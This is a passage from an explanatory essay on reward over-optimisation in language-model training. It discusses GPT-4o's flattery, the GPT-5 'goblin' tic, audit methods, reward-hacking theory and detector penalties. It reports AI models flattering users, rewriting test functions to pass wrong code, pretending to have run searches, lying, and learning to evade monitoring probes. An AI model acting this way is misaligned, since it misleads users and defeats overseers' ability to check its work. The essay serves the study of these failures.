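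Later studies found similar results. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) found that an AI with an objective persona scored 3.76 for satisfaction, compared with 4.41 for the baseline. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that real conversations with Claude had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average when a classifier had flagged them for "disempowerment potential", roughly a risk that the AI distorts the user's judgement or choices.

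Having someone other than the user judge the answers might reduce sycophancy. Lambert quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who suspects that sycophancy arises when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' controlled edits, outside raters were evenly split over flattering versions. But participants in Cheng and colleagues' first experiment, who were also outsiders, preferred the sycophantic answer after being asked to imagine themselves as the user.

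In its first response, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That should help with bad advice whose consequences become obvious, as it did for the shopping assistants in *RLHS*. It won't help much if a developer measures long-term satisfaction by how often people come back, because users were also more likely to return daily to HH.

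The test did not measure the behaviour itself. Cheng and colleagues used one such measure, based on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged that all of these writers were, but eleven language models told them otherwise in 51% of cases, on average. The score depends on the community's verdict, not on whether the writer likes the answer. Forum verdicts reflect only one community's norms, so a developer would want other reference answers as well. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, so such tests were not new in 2025.

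Users complained about HH within days despite its high approval. One possible reason is that its critics were OpenAI's most vocal users, who may not have resembled the average person in the A/B test. Flattery may also be easier to recognise when people share responses publicly. Someone told that their business idea is brilliant might believe it until they see screenshots of the same praise for a café that serves soggy cereal.

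The model therefore clearly exploited users' approval. It is less clear that it was over-optimised in the strict sense, because nobody has published a measurement of whether the update left users worse off overall. Lambert says the updated model may have been a far better assistant for most tasks and may have failed only at personal reflection and debate.

#### The promised changes

In its longer account, OpenAI promised to let problems in areas such as deception, hallucination and personality block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to evaluate models for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, let volunteers try models early.

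OpenAI carried out at least part of this. According to the GPT-5 system card, quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, the sycophancy score on fixed prompts fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. OpenAI still ran A/B tests, but it now measured what the model did as well as whether people liked it. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* added an evaluation of emotional reliance, which had not been part of the release process in April.

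Some users found GPT-5 cold, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the head of ChatGPT told staff in October that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A successful fix can therefore look like a regression when it is measured by user approval.

### Goblins from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5

The second failure grew out of the choice of personalities that OpenAI offered after the first. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the goblin habit to training for one of these personalities, Nerdy, whose system prompt asked for a playful and wise mentor.

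The first clear sign came after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Users complained that the model was overfamiliar, so OpenAI began counting its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked to include them in the count. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming and did not investigate further.

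None of the usual warning signs would have revealed the rise in goblin mentions. OpenAI notes that no evaluation score collapsed and no training metric spiked. The policy would also have changed very little, since if one response in 10,000 mentioned a goblin before, a 175% rise adds only about 0.0001 nats of KL divergence.

Mentions of goblins rose further with GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and this time OpenAI looked at where they occurred. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions, or about 78 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. If the model had picked up a trend from the internet, the mentions should have been spread more evenly.

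OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare responses to the same task during reinforcement learning, some with "goblin" or "gremlin" and some without. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored the responses with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. If these words had no effect on the score, the figure should be around 50%.

This is strong evidence of which reward was responsible, but it shows less clearly what that reward measured. Responses that mention goblins are probably more playful in other ways too, so the reward may have favoured playfulness and increased mentions of goblins as a side effect. Replacing only the creature in a response and scoring it again would show whether the reward favoured goblins themselves or the playfulness around them. OpenAI reports how many datasets showed the preference but not how large it was.

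The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but goblin mentions without the prompt rose by nearly the same proportion during training. When both grow at the same rate, Nerdy's share of the total doesn't change, so its 66.7% share was evidence of where the habit came from but could not have shown that it was spreading. The same figure means that withdrawing Nerdy, as OpenAI did in mid-March, could remove only about two-thirds of the mentions.

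OpenAI describes a feedback loop that can carry a habit from one model to the next:

1. Training rewards a playful style, and some of the rewarded responses contain the tic.
2. The policy writes the tic more often.
3. Developers reuse some of the policy's responses as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate them.
4. The model trained on those examples produces the tic more readily.

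After step 3, a model can learn the habit from the data without a reward, which is how GPT-5.5 acquired it. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. Its fine-tuning data contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

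Employees noticed the goblins as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex. OpenAI added an instruction to avoid creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reports that people outside the company found the instruction before OpenAI gave any explanation. The instruction suppressed the habit without removing it from the model, and OpenAI published a command that deletes the instruction for users who want the goblins back.

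### How the two cases differ

| | Flattery in GPT-4o | Goblins in GPT-5 models |
|---|---|---|
| First alarm | Expert testers, before launch | Users' complaints, then one researcher's request |
| Time to a remedy | Three days from full release to rollback | About four months from the first count to withdrawing Nerdy |
| Likely source | Users' ratings, and their weight in the reward | A score meant to encourage one personality |
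| What the investigation achieved | Explained the failure after the rollback | Found the cause, too late for GPT-5.5 |

People reported the problem in both cases. The slower response to the goblins is understandable because they did little harm, but the delay still caused a problem, since a new model had begun training in the meantime.

The source of the fault determines which audits could have worked. The Nerdy score favoured something its designers had not asked for, and comparing its scores on similar responses exposed this. The same audit could have shown that a reward based on thumbs-up ratings favoured flattery. But a developer who checked that preference against more ratings would have found nothing wrong, because users did approve of the flattery.

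OpenAI's explanation of the goblins is also better supported than its explanation of the flattery. The company compared responses to the same task and tracked the goblin habit with and without the prompt. For GPT-4o, it published an early assessment that several changes "may have played a part", but no experiment that removed them one at a time. Neither account includes the most direct test, retraining the model without the suspect reward to see whether the fault disappears.

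### Audits that succeed out of sight

Two published failures are very little evidence of how often audits work. If two faults reached users, there were about four in total if audits catch half of them, and about 200 if audits catch 99%. Either total is consistent with what the public knows, because faults that OpenAI corrects before release are seldom reported. Lambert, who guesses that a release involves hundreds of signals, finds it in some ways impressive that such failures aren't more common.

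OpenAI has since published some evidence about audits before release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take real conversations with an earlier model, have the new model write the next response, and search the responses for misbehaviour. Applied in retrospect to GPT-5.1, this method would have revealed "calculator hacking", in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. This is a single success on a fairly common behaviour, and the researchers call the evidence limited. For GPT-5.4, they predicted 1.7 cases of the same behaviour per 100,000 responses, but the actual figure was 35.2.

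The method can also miss a fault that nobody has classed as one. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4, but not sycophancy or verbal tics. They also searched real GPT-5.4 conversations for new kinds of misalignment and found none, although users and staff were noticing more goblins in its responses. They concluded that no new kind occurred in more than about 0.003% of responses, but this assumes that the search recognises any kind that appears at least ten times in the sample.

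Replayed conversations could still be useful for finding tics. Both models answer the same prompts, so a developer could compare how often each word appears in their responses without suspecting any particular word in advance. If "goblin" rose from 1 to 2.75 responses in 10,000, about 400,000 responses from each model would usually be enough to detect the increase, even after correcting for 50,000 other words tested at the same time. The comparison would also flag many harmless changes, so somebody would have to read through the list.

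The public record is selective in other ways. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced voluntary reports of misalignment, starting with six from the previous six months. These add to the record, but OpenAI chooses which to publish, and they don't show how many faults its audits caught or missed. Both failures described here were also easy to notice. Users can recognise absurd praise or a stray mention of goblins without knowing the right answer to their question, but they have no reason to complain about a wrong answer that persuades them.

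## Whether acting on an alarm stops the divergence

OpenAI dealt with GPT-4o's flattery by going back to an earlier model, and with the goblins by removing a reward and filtering the training data. A developer who gets an alarm during training has similar options. It can stop and return to an earlier checkpoint, collect new labels and retrain the reward model, change the reward, or keep training with a penalty for whatever the detector flags. Only returning to a checkpoint has a simple guarantee, and that guarantee still depends on the people who supply the labels.

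### Returning to an earlier checkpoint

Over-optimisation does no lasting harm if the developer has saved better checkpoints and can tell which ones they are. Suppose that people label a fresh random sample of responses from each of k checkpoints, one of which is the starting policy. Let Vᵢ be the true value of checkpoint i on a scale from 0 to 1, and let Eᵢ be the average label in its sample. Call the checkpoint with the highest estimate a and the truly best one b. If every estimate is within ε of the true value, then

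V_a ≥ E_a − ε ≥ E_b − ε ≥ V_b − 2ε

The middle step holds because a has the highest estimate, and the other two follow from the accuracy of the estimates. The chosen checkpoint is therefore at most 2ε worse than either the best one audited or the starting policy.

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, shows how many labels this takes. With n independent labels between 0 and 1, the chance that their average is off by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2nε²). The chance that at least one of k averages is off by that much is at most k times as large. Setting this to 5% gives

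n = log(2k/0.05) / (2ε²)

For 20 checkpoints and ε = 0.05, this is about 1,340 labels per checkpoint, or 27,000 in total. Auditing only five checkpoints would still require 1,060 labels for each. Reducing ε has a much larger effect, and an ε of 0.01 requires about 33,400 labels per checkpoint. Hoeffding's inequality gives a conservative estimate because it covers every possible distribution of labels. A normal approximation gives about 910 instead of 1,340.

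Even with 27,000 labels and the guarantee, the chosen checkpoint could be 10 points worse than the best one, which is more than the 8-point gain in win rate from Akter and colleagues' corrections. The loss would usually be much smaller, because the worst case requires one estimate to be far too high and another far too low.

The argument doesn't depend on a detector, but an alarm can still save money by indicating when further training is probably pointless and which part of the run is worth labeling. However, the guarantee covers only audited checkpoints, so ending a run early on a false alarm can forfeit any improvement that would have followed.

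The guarantee also assumes that the average label measures true preference. If raters overrate some checkpoints by up to B, the possible loss grows to 2ε + B, and collecting more labels does not reduce B. In Wen and colleagues' study, selecting by rater approval would have favoured the more persuasive policy.

The prompts have to be an independent random sample of what users will ask. Ten labels on one prompt provide less information than one label on each of ten prompts. A failure confined to a few topics can also have little effect on overall approval. For example, if 4% of conversations concern personal problems and approval of those answers falls from 70% to zero, overall approval falls by only 2.8 percentage points.

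Rare harms also barely change an average, and a random sample can miss them. If a harm occurs in one response out of 1,000, a random sample of 1,340 labelled responses has a 26% chance of containing no examples. A developer has to search for such harms separately.

#### A stopping rule without labels

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) derive a rule that needs no labels during training if the developer knows how wrong the proxy could be. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. Average reward is a linear function of these frequencies, so every reward function corresponds to a direction, and the angle between two directions measures how much the rewards disagree.

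Suppose the directions of the true reward and the proxy reward differ by at most θ. If training moves the policy at an angle φ to the proxy's direction, its angle to the true reward's direction could be as large as φ + θ. Once that sum exceeds 90°, true reward may be falling. The rule therefore stops training when the proxy reward gained per unit of movement drops below sin θ times its maximum. If θ is 30°, training stops when that gain drops below half its maximum.

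Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small simulated environments such as grids and trees. Without the rule, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. The rule prevented the fall every time, but it lost 10–44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops training as soon as any reward within the angle θ could start to fall. If the developer sets θ too small, the guarantee no longer holds. Nobody knows θ for a language model's reward model, and estimating it would take trusted labels, so the rule may not save many of them.

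### Retraining the reward model

Going back to an earlier checkpoint leaves the reward model's errors in place, so another run from there may find the same exploits. Retraining the reward model on labels for the current policy's responses can correct those errors. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied the effect of doing this repeatedly in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*.

In each of four rounds, the latest policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled them. A new proxy with 70 or 160 million parameters learned from the labels, and a 410-million-parameter policy then trained against it for 6,000 PPO steps with a very weak KL penalty. Most settings had eight random seeds.

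In the first round, the gold score collapsed beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats and became negative. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores had narrowed. But the gains levelled off after about three rounds for most methods, and a little over-optimisation remained after four, whatever the settings.

Diminishing returns roughly match the curve from Gao and colleagues, which implies that k rounds add βd·log k to the gain from a single round. The second round therefore adds 0.69βd, the third 0.41βd and the fourth 0.29βd. The match is only loose because the formula assumes that each round continues from the previous policy, whereas Wolf and colleagues got their best results by restarting.

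The results depended heavily on whether training restarted from an earlier policy. When each round continued from the previous policy, the policy over-optimised again in the second round and did not recover. Its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting each round partway between the previous round's starting and final policies worked better, but the most over-optimised runs still did not recover. A developer who gets an alarm would therefore do well to return to an earlier policy before retraining.

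Reward models did best when they trained on the labels from every round, which covered 4,000 instructions by the end. Those that trained only on labels for the latest 1,000 instructions still avoided the collapse, so labels on fresh responses help even when the total amount of data stays the same.

The gold model applied the same standard in every round, regardless of the policy's outputs. Human raters might become less reliable as the policy becomes more persuasive, and the next reward model would learn their mistakes.

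Another difficulty is that two responses from the same policy may share the exploit. If both are padded, comparing them doesn't show whether padding is good, and if the reward model gives both the same bonus for padding, that bonus cancels out of its loss. Comparing the current policy's answers with those of an earlier checkpoint would avoid this.

#### Updating without new labels

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents R2M, a method intended to keep the reward model up to date without new human labels. R2M passes the policy's last-layer activations for each response to the reward model through a small attention module, and gives these activations more influence as training proceeds. After each policy update, it takes the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt, treats the higher one as preferred, and updates the attention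 module and the final scoring layer.

The table compares R2M with the same reinforcement learning algorithm and a frozen reward model.

| Measure | Frozen reward model | R2M |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate in AlpacaEval 2, Qwen2.5-3B | 26.0% | 31.2% |
| Win rate in AlpacaEval 2, Llama-3-8B | 30.2% | 38.2% |
| Win rate on Reddit summaries | 75.3% | 81.6% |
| Reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs | 72.3% | 77.4–78.6% |

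AlpacaEval 2 is an automatic test in which a language model judges the answers. R2M's answers on this test were somewhat shorter than those of the comparison policies, so padding does not explain its higher win rates.

These gains do not show that R2M can correct an exploit. If an exploit gets the highest score, the update treats it as the preferred response and reinforces it, so any correction has to come from the policy's activations. Huang and colleagues give some reason to expect one, since they found that activations were more alike for responses with the same human preference label than for responses with different labels. But they measured the reward model's accuracy on an existing dataset, where the trained policy's exploits may not appear. R2M also moved policies further from their starting point and raised their proxy scores, which happens in both successful training and over-optimisation.

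### Why a corrected reward is still a proxy

A developer can also change the reward directly, for example by subtracting points for length or reducing the score of suspicious responses. It would be ideal to correct the proxy until it was safe to maximise. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define what that would mean. Let J(π) be a policy's average true reward and P(π) its average proxy reward. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

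P(π′) > P(π) and J(π′) < J(π)

If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and raising the proxy reward can never lower the true reward, whatever path training takes.

Some imperfect proxies meet this standard when the choices are simple. In one of their examples, a robot can clean any combination of three equally important rooms. A reward for cleaning the attic and the bedroom ignores the kitchen, but it never favours a worse combination over a better one. A reward for cleaning only the attic fails the standard because it favours cleaning the attic over cleaning both of the other rooms.

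Language models are harder because they choose responses with probabilities. Consider one prompt with three possible answers:

| Answer | True value | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Fair | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Bad | 0 | 0 |

The proxy ranks the good, fair and bad answers correctly, but raising the proxy reward can still lower the true value. A policy that always gives the fair answer has a true value of 0.6 and a proxy reward of 0.5. A policy that gives the good answer 55% of the time and the bad one 45% of the time averages 0.55 on both, so switching to it raises the proxy reward and lowers the true value. Unless the fair answer's proxy reward is exactly 0.6, some mixture of good and bad answers will cause this problem.

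Skalse and colleagues prove this in general for finite environments. If policies can choose actions with any probabilities, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or give every policy the same reward. The result still holds when only policies with a high proxy reward are considered, because the theorem applies to any set that contains all the small variations on some policy. The policies within a KL limit normally form such a set too.

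Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite list of policies, at least two of which behave differently, some imperfect but informative proxy is unhackable. This helps explain why choosing among 20 checkpoints is easier than training safely, because the estimates only have to rank 20 policies.

Adding a detector does not get around the theorem. If D(x, y) is the detector's suspicion of a response, the new reward is

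r(x, y) − λ·D(x, y)

Like ARA's gated reward, this is again a learned score, and maximising it favours responses that the reward model overrates and the detector misses.

Despite the theorem, a hackable proxy need not lead to exploitation in practice. Skalse and colleagues call their definition of hackability arguably too strict. It counts pairs of policies that training would never reach, and it treats a tiny loss of true reward the same as a large one. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a threshold for true reward instead. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates this definition, a proxy that correlates with true reward under the starting policy is hackable only if the policy that maximises the proxy earns less true reward than the starting policy. The 2025 paper proves that its method of correcting a proxy with feedback meets this standard.

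A policy can be over-optimised and still meet the looser standard of being no worse than the starting policy. In the best-of-n illustration, quality peaks at 6.25 nats and returns to its starting level at 25 nats, so a policy anywhere between those two points meets the standard despite being past the peak.

### Making honest improvement pay better

A detector only has to make honest improvement earn more reward than exploitation for the policies that training reaches, even if the reward can still be hacked. *Steering RL Training* (2025), a benchmark posted on LessWrong, tested this on programming problems. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model earned 0.5 points for a correctly formatted answer and 3 more for passing a test function. The model could write its own version of that function, and after ordinary training it used this loophole to pass wrong solutions 79% of the time.

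The researchers tried two ways of using a detector: a penalty, which subtracts 3 points from flagged responses, and screening, which leaves flagged responses out of the training update. In this setting, a penalty based on a detector that was always correct kept exploitation near zero, and the policy solved more problems than one trained with the loophole closed. A penalty based on a probe also worked in all three runs, even though the probe was only about 80% accurate during training. Screening was less reliable. Across the different detectors, exploitation exceeded 20% in four screening runs and one penalty run.

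In runs that still ended in exploitation, the accuracy of the probes and language-model judges fell by about 16 points between the start and end of training. Only one of these runs used a probe, for screening, and its accuracy began high and then dropped sharply. In runs that did not end in exploitation, accuracy fell slightly or rose. The larger drop may be evasion, but the researchers had too few runs to be sure, and accuracy can fall without evasion. Exploits are rare at the start of training and common at the end, so a detector that correctly clears 95% of honest responses but catches only 79% of exploits would lose up to 16 points.

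In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) repeated the programming experiment with ten seeds and twice as many training steps. They confirmed that training against a monitor can teach a model to hide misbehaviour instead of giving it up. Most runs with a simple probe or judge penalty still ended in exploitation. The 2025 experiment may have succeeded because its probe was trained on examples of this loophole, whereas the simple 2026 probe was trained on other datasets. A 2026 probe trained on exploits from earlier runs did suppress the behaviour.

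#### The arithmetic of a penalty

Wong and colleagues also created artificial detectors by reversing a random share of correct verdicts. Detectors that were 70% or 90% accurate did at least as well as the real probe and judge, which had similar or higher accuracy before training. A policy can learn which exploits a probe tends to miss, which it cannot do when the detector's errors are random.

With random errors, the comparison between honesty and exploitation is simple. Suppose that the detector is 90% accurate, the penalty is p, and an honest attempt solves a share s of the problems. The average rewards in the programming task are

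honest attempt: 0.5 + 3s − 0.1p
exploit: 3.5 − 0.9p

| Share solved honestly | Honest attempt, p = 3 | Exploit, p = 3 | Honest attempt, p = 4 | Exploit, p = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.70 | −0.10 |
| 35% | 1.25 | 0.80 | 1.15 | −0.10 |

With a penalty of 3, exploitation has a higher expected reward than an honest attempt on any problem that the policy solves less than 20% of the time. With a penalty of 4, an honest attempt has the higher expected reward even on problems that the policy never solves. Easier problems also raise the expected reward for honest attempts, which is one reason to train on them. In Wong and colleagues' experiments without a detector, exploitation appeared in 60% of runs on easy problems and in every run on hard ones.

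*hacktrace* (2026), a detector for cheating in code generation, shows that a larger penalty can reduce cheating. With penalty weights of 1 or less, a detected shortcut could still earn more than an honest failure. At a weight of 1, 30–39% of apparent successes were cheats after 120 steps. At a weight of 10, only 1.5% were. Policies trained with a large penalty also honestly passed hidden tests more often, in 16–17% of attempts compared with 3–6% without one.

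Too large a penalty can dominate the reward. When Wong and colleagues doubled the weight of a penalty that rose with the detector's suspicion score, the model came to give almost only wrong answers in 40% of runs.

The same reasoning applies to a learned reward model. Suppose that an exploit adds b points without adding value, and the detector flags a share q of exploits and f of honest responses. Honesty pays better if

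p · (q − f) > b

With a detection rate of q = 0.8 and a false positive rate of f = 0.1, the penalty has to be about 1.4 times the bonus. But the Evaluator Stress Test detected only 12% of flattering agreement and had a false positive rate of about 6%, so a penalty based on that test alone would have to be about 17 times the bonus. A penalty large enough to offset the bonus for list-like padding could therefore be too small to offset the bonus for flattery, and training would then favour flattery.

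#### Honest policies despite an incentive to lie

The best evidence for optimism in preference training comes from Cundy and Gleave's *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025). They built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. They trained a probe on 5% of the data to detect lies, then used it to help simulated raters label the rest. Truthful answers scored 1 point, detected lies −1 and undetected lies 2.

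If the probe catches a share q of lies, a lie gets an average reward of 2 − 3q, so telling the truth gets a higher reward once q exceeds a third. In this scheme, careful raters review every flagged answer, so a false alarm adds work for the raters but doesn't reduce the reward for honesty. An undetected lie still gets the highest reward, so a policy that could reliably evade the probe would do best by lying.

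Some policies did this, lying more than 85% of the time, when trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm in which the policy writes new responses throughout training. But when the probe detected enough lies, or the KL penalty was strong enough, GRPO produced honest policies. DPO, which learns from a fixed set of responses, kept deception below 25% at realistic detection rates. So a detector can steer training towards honesty even when a lie it misses would earn the highest reward, because the policy may never find that lie during training.

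The conditions were favourable. The starting models had already learned to be honest, so the KL penalty pulled the policy towards honesty, and every lie contradicted information in the prompt. The probe also read the original model's activations, not the trained policy's, so the policy could evade it only by changing the text it produced.

That last choice seems sensible for other detectors too. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, two monitors that only adjusted the reward still worked after training. When the researchers instead put a monitor's output directly into the training loss, it no longer flagged any responses, and this happened with all four monitors and all three seeds. Training can then change the policy's activations until the monitor stops flagging responses, whether or not the behaviour changes.

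Wong and colleagues obtained encouraging results on sycophancy, which is closer to ordinary RLHF than rewriting a test function. A model answered medical questions in which the patient suggested a diagnosis, and it earned half marks for agreeing with a wrong one. A simple probe penalty didn't reduce this agreement. A more sensitive probe, combined with easier questions and screening, reduced it by 22.4 points, to the level of a policy trained without the flawed reward, but performance fell by 1.2 points. A stronger judge with a lower threshold and easier questions matched that reduction without the performance loss. On a third task, writing biographies, the improved judge eliminated the rewarded fabrication, but the improved probe reduced it by only 9 points. The probe had caught 68% of exploits in its training data but only about 30% of those that emerged.

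A second detector not used in training can help distinguish real improvement from evasion, but it may share the first detector's blind spots. In three of Wong and colleagues' runs, accuracy fell by 43% for the judge used in training and by 30–34% for three other judges.
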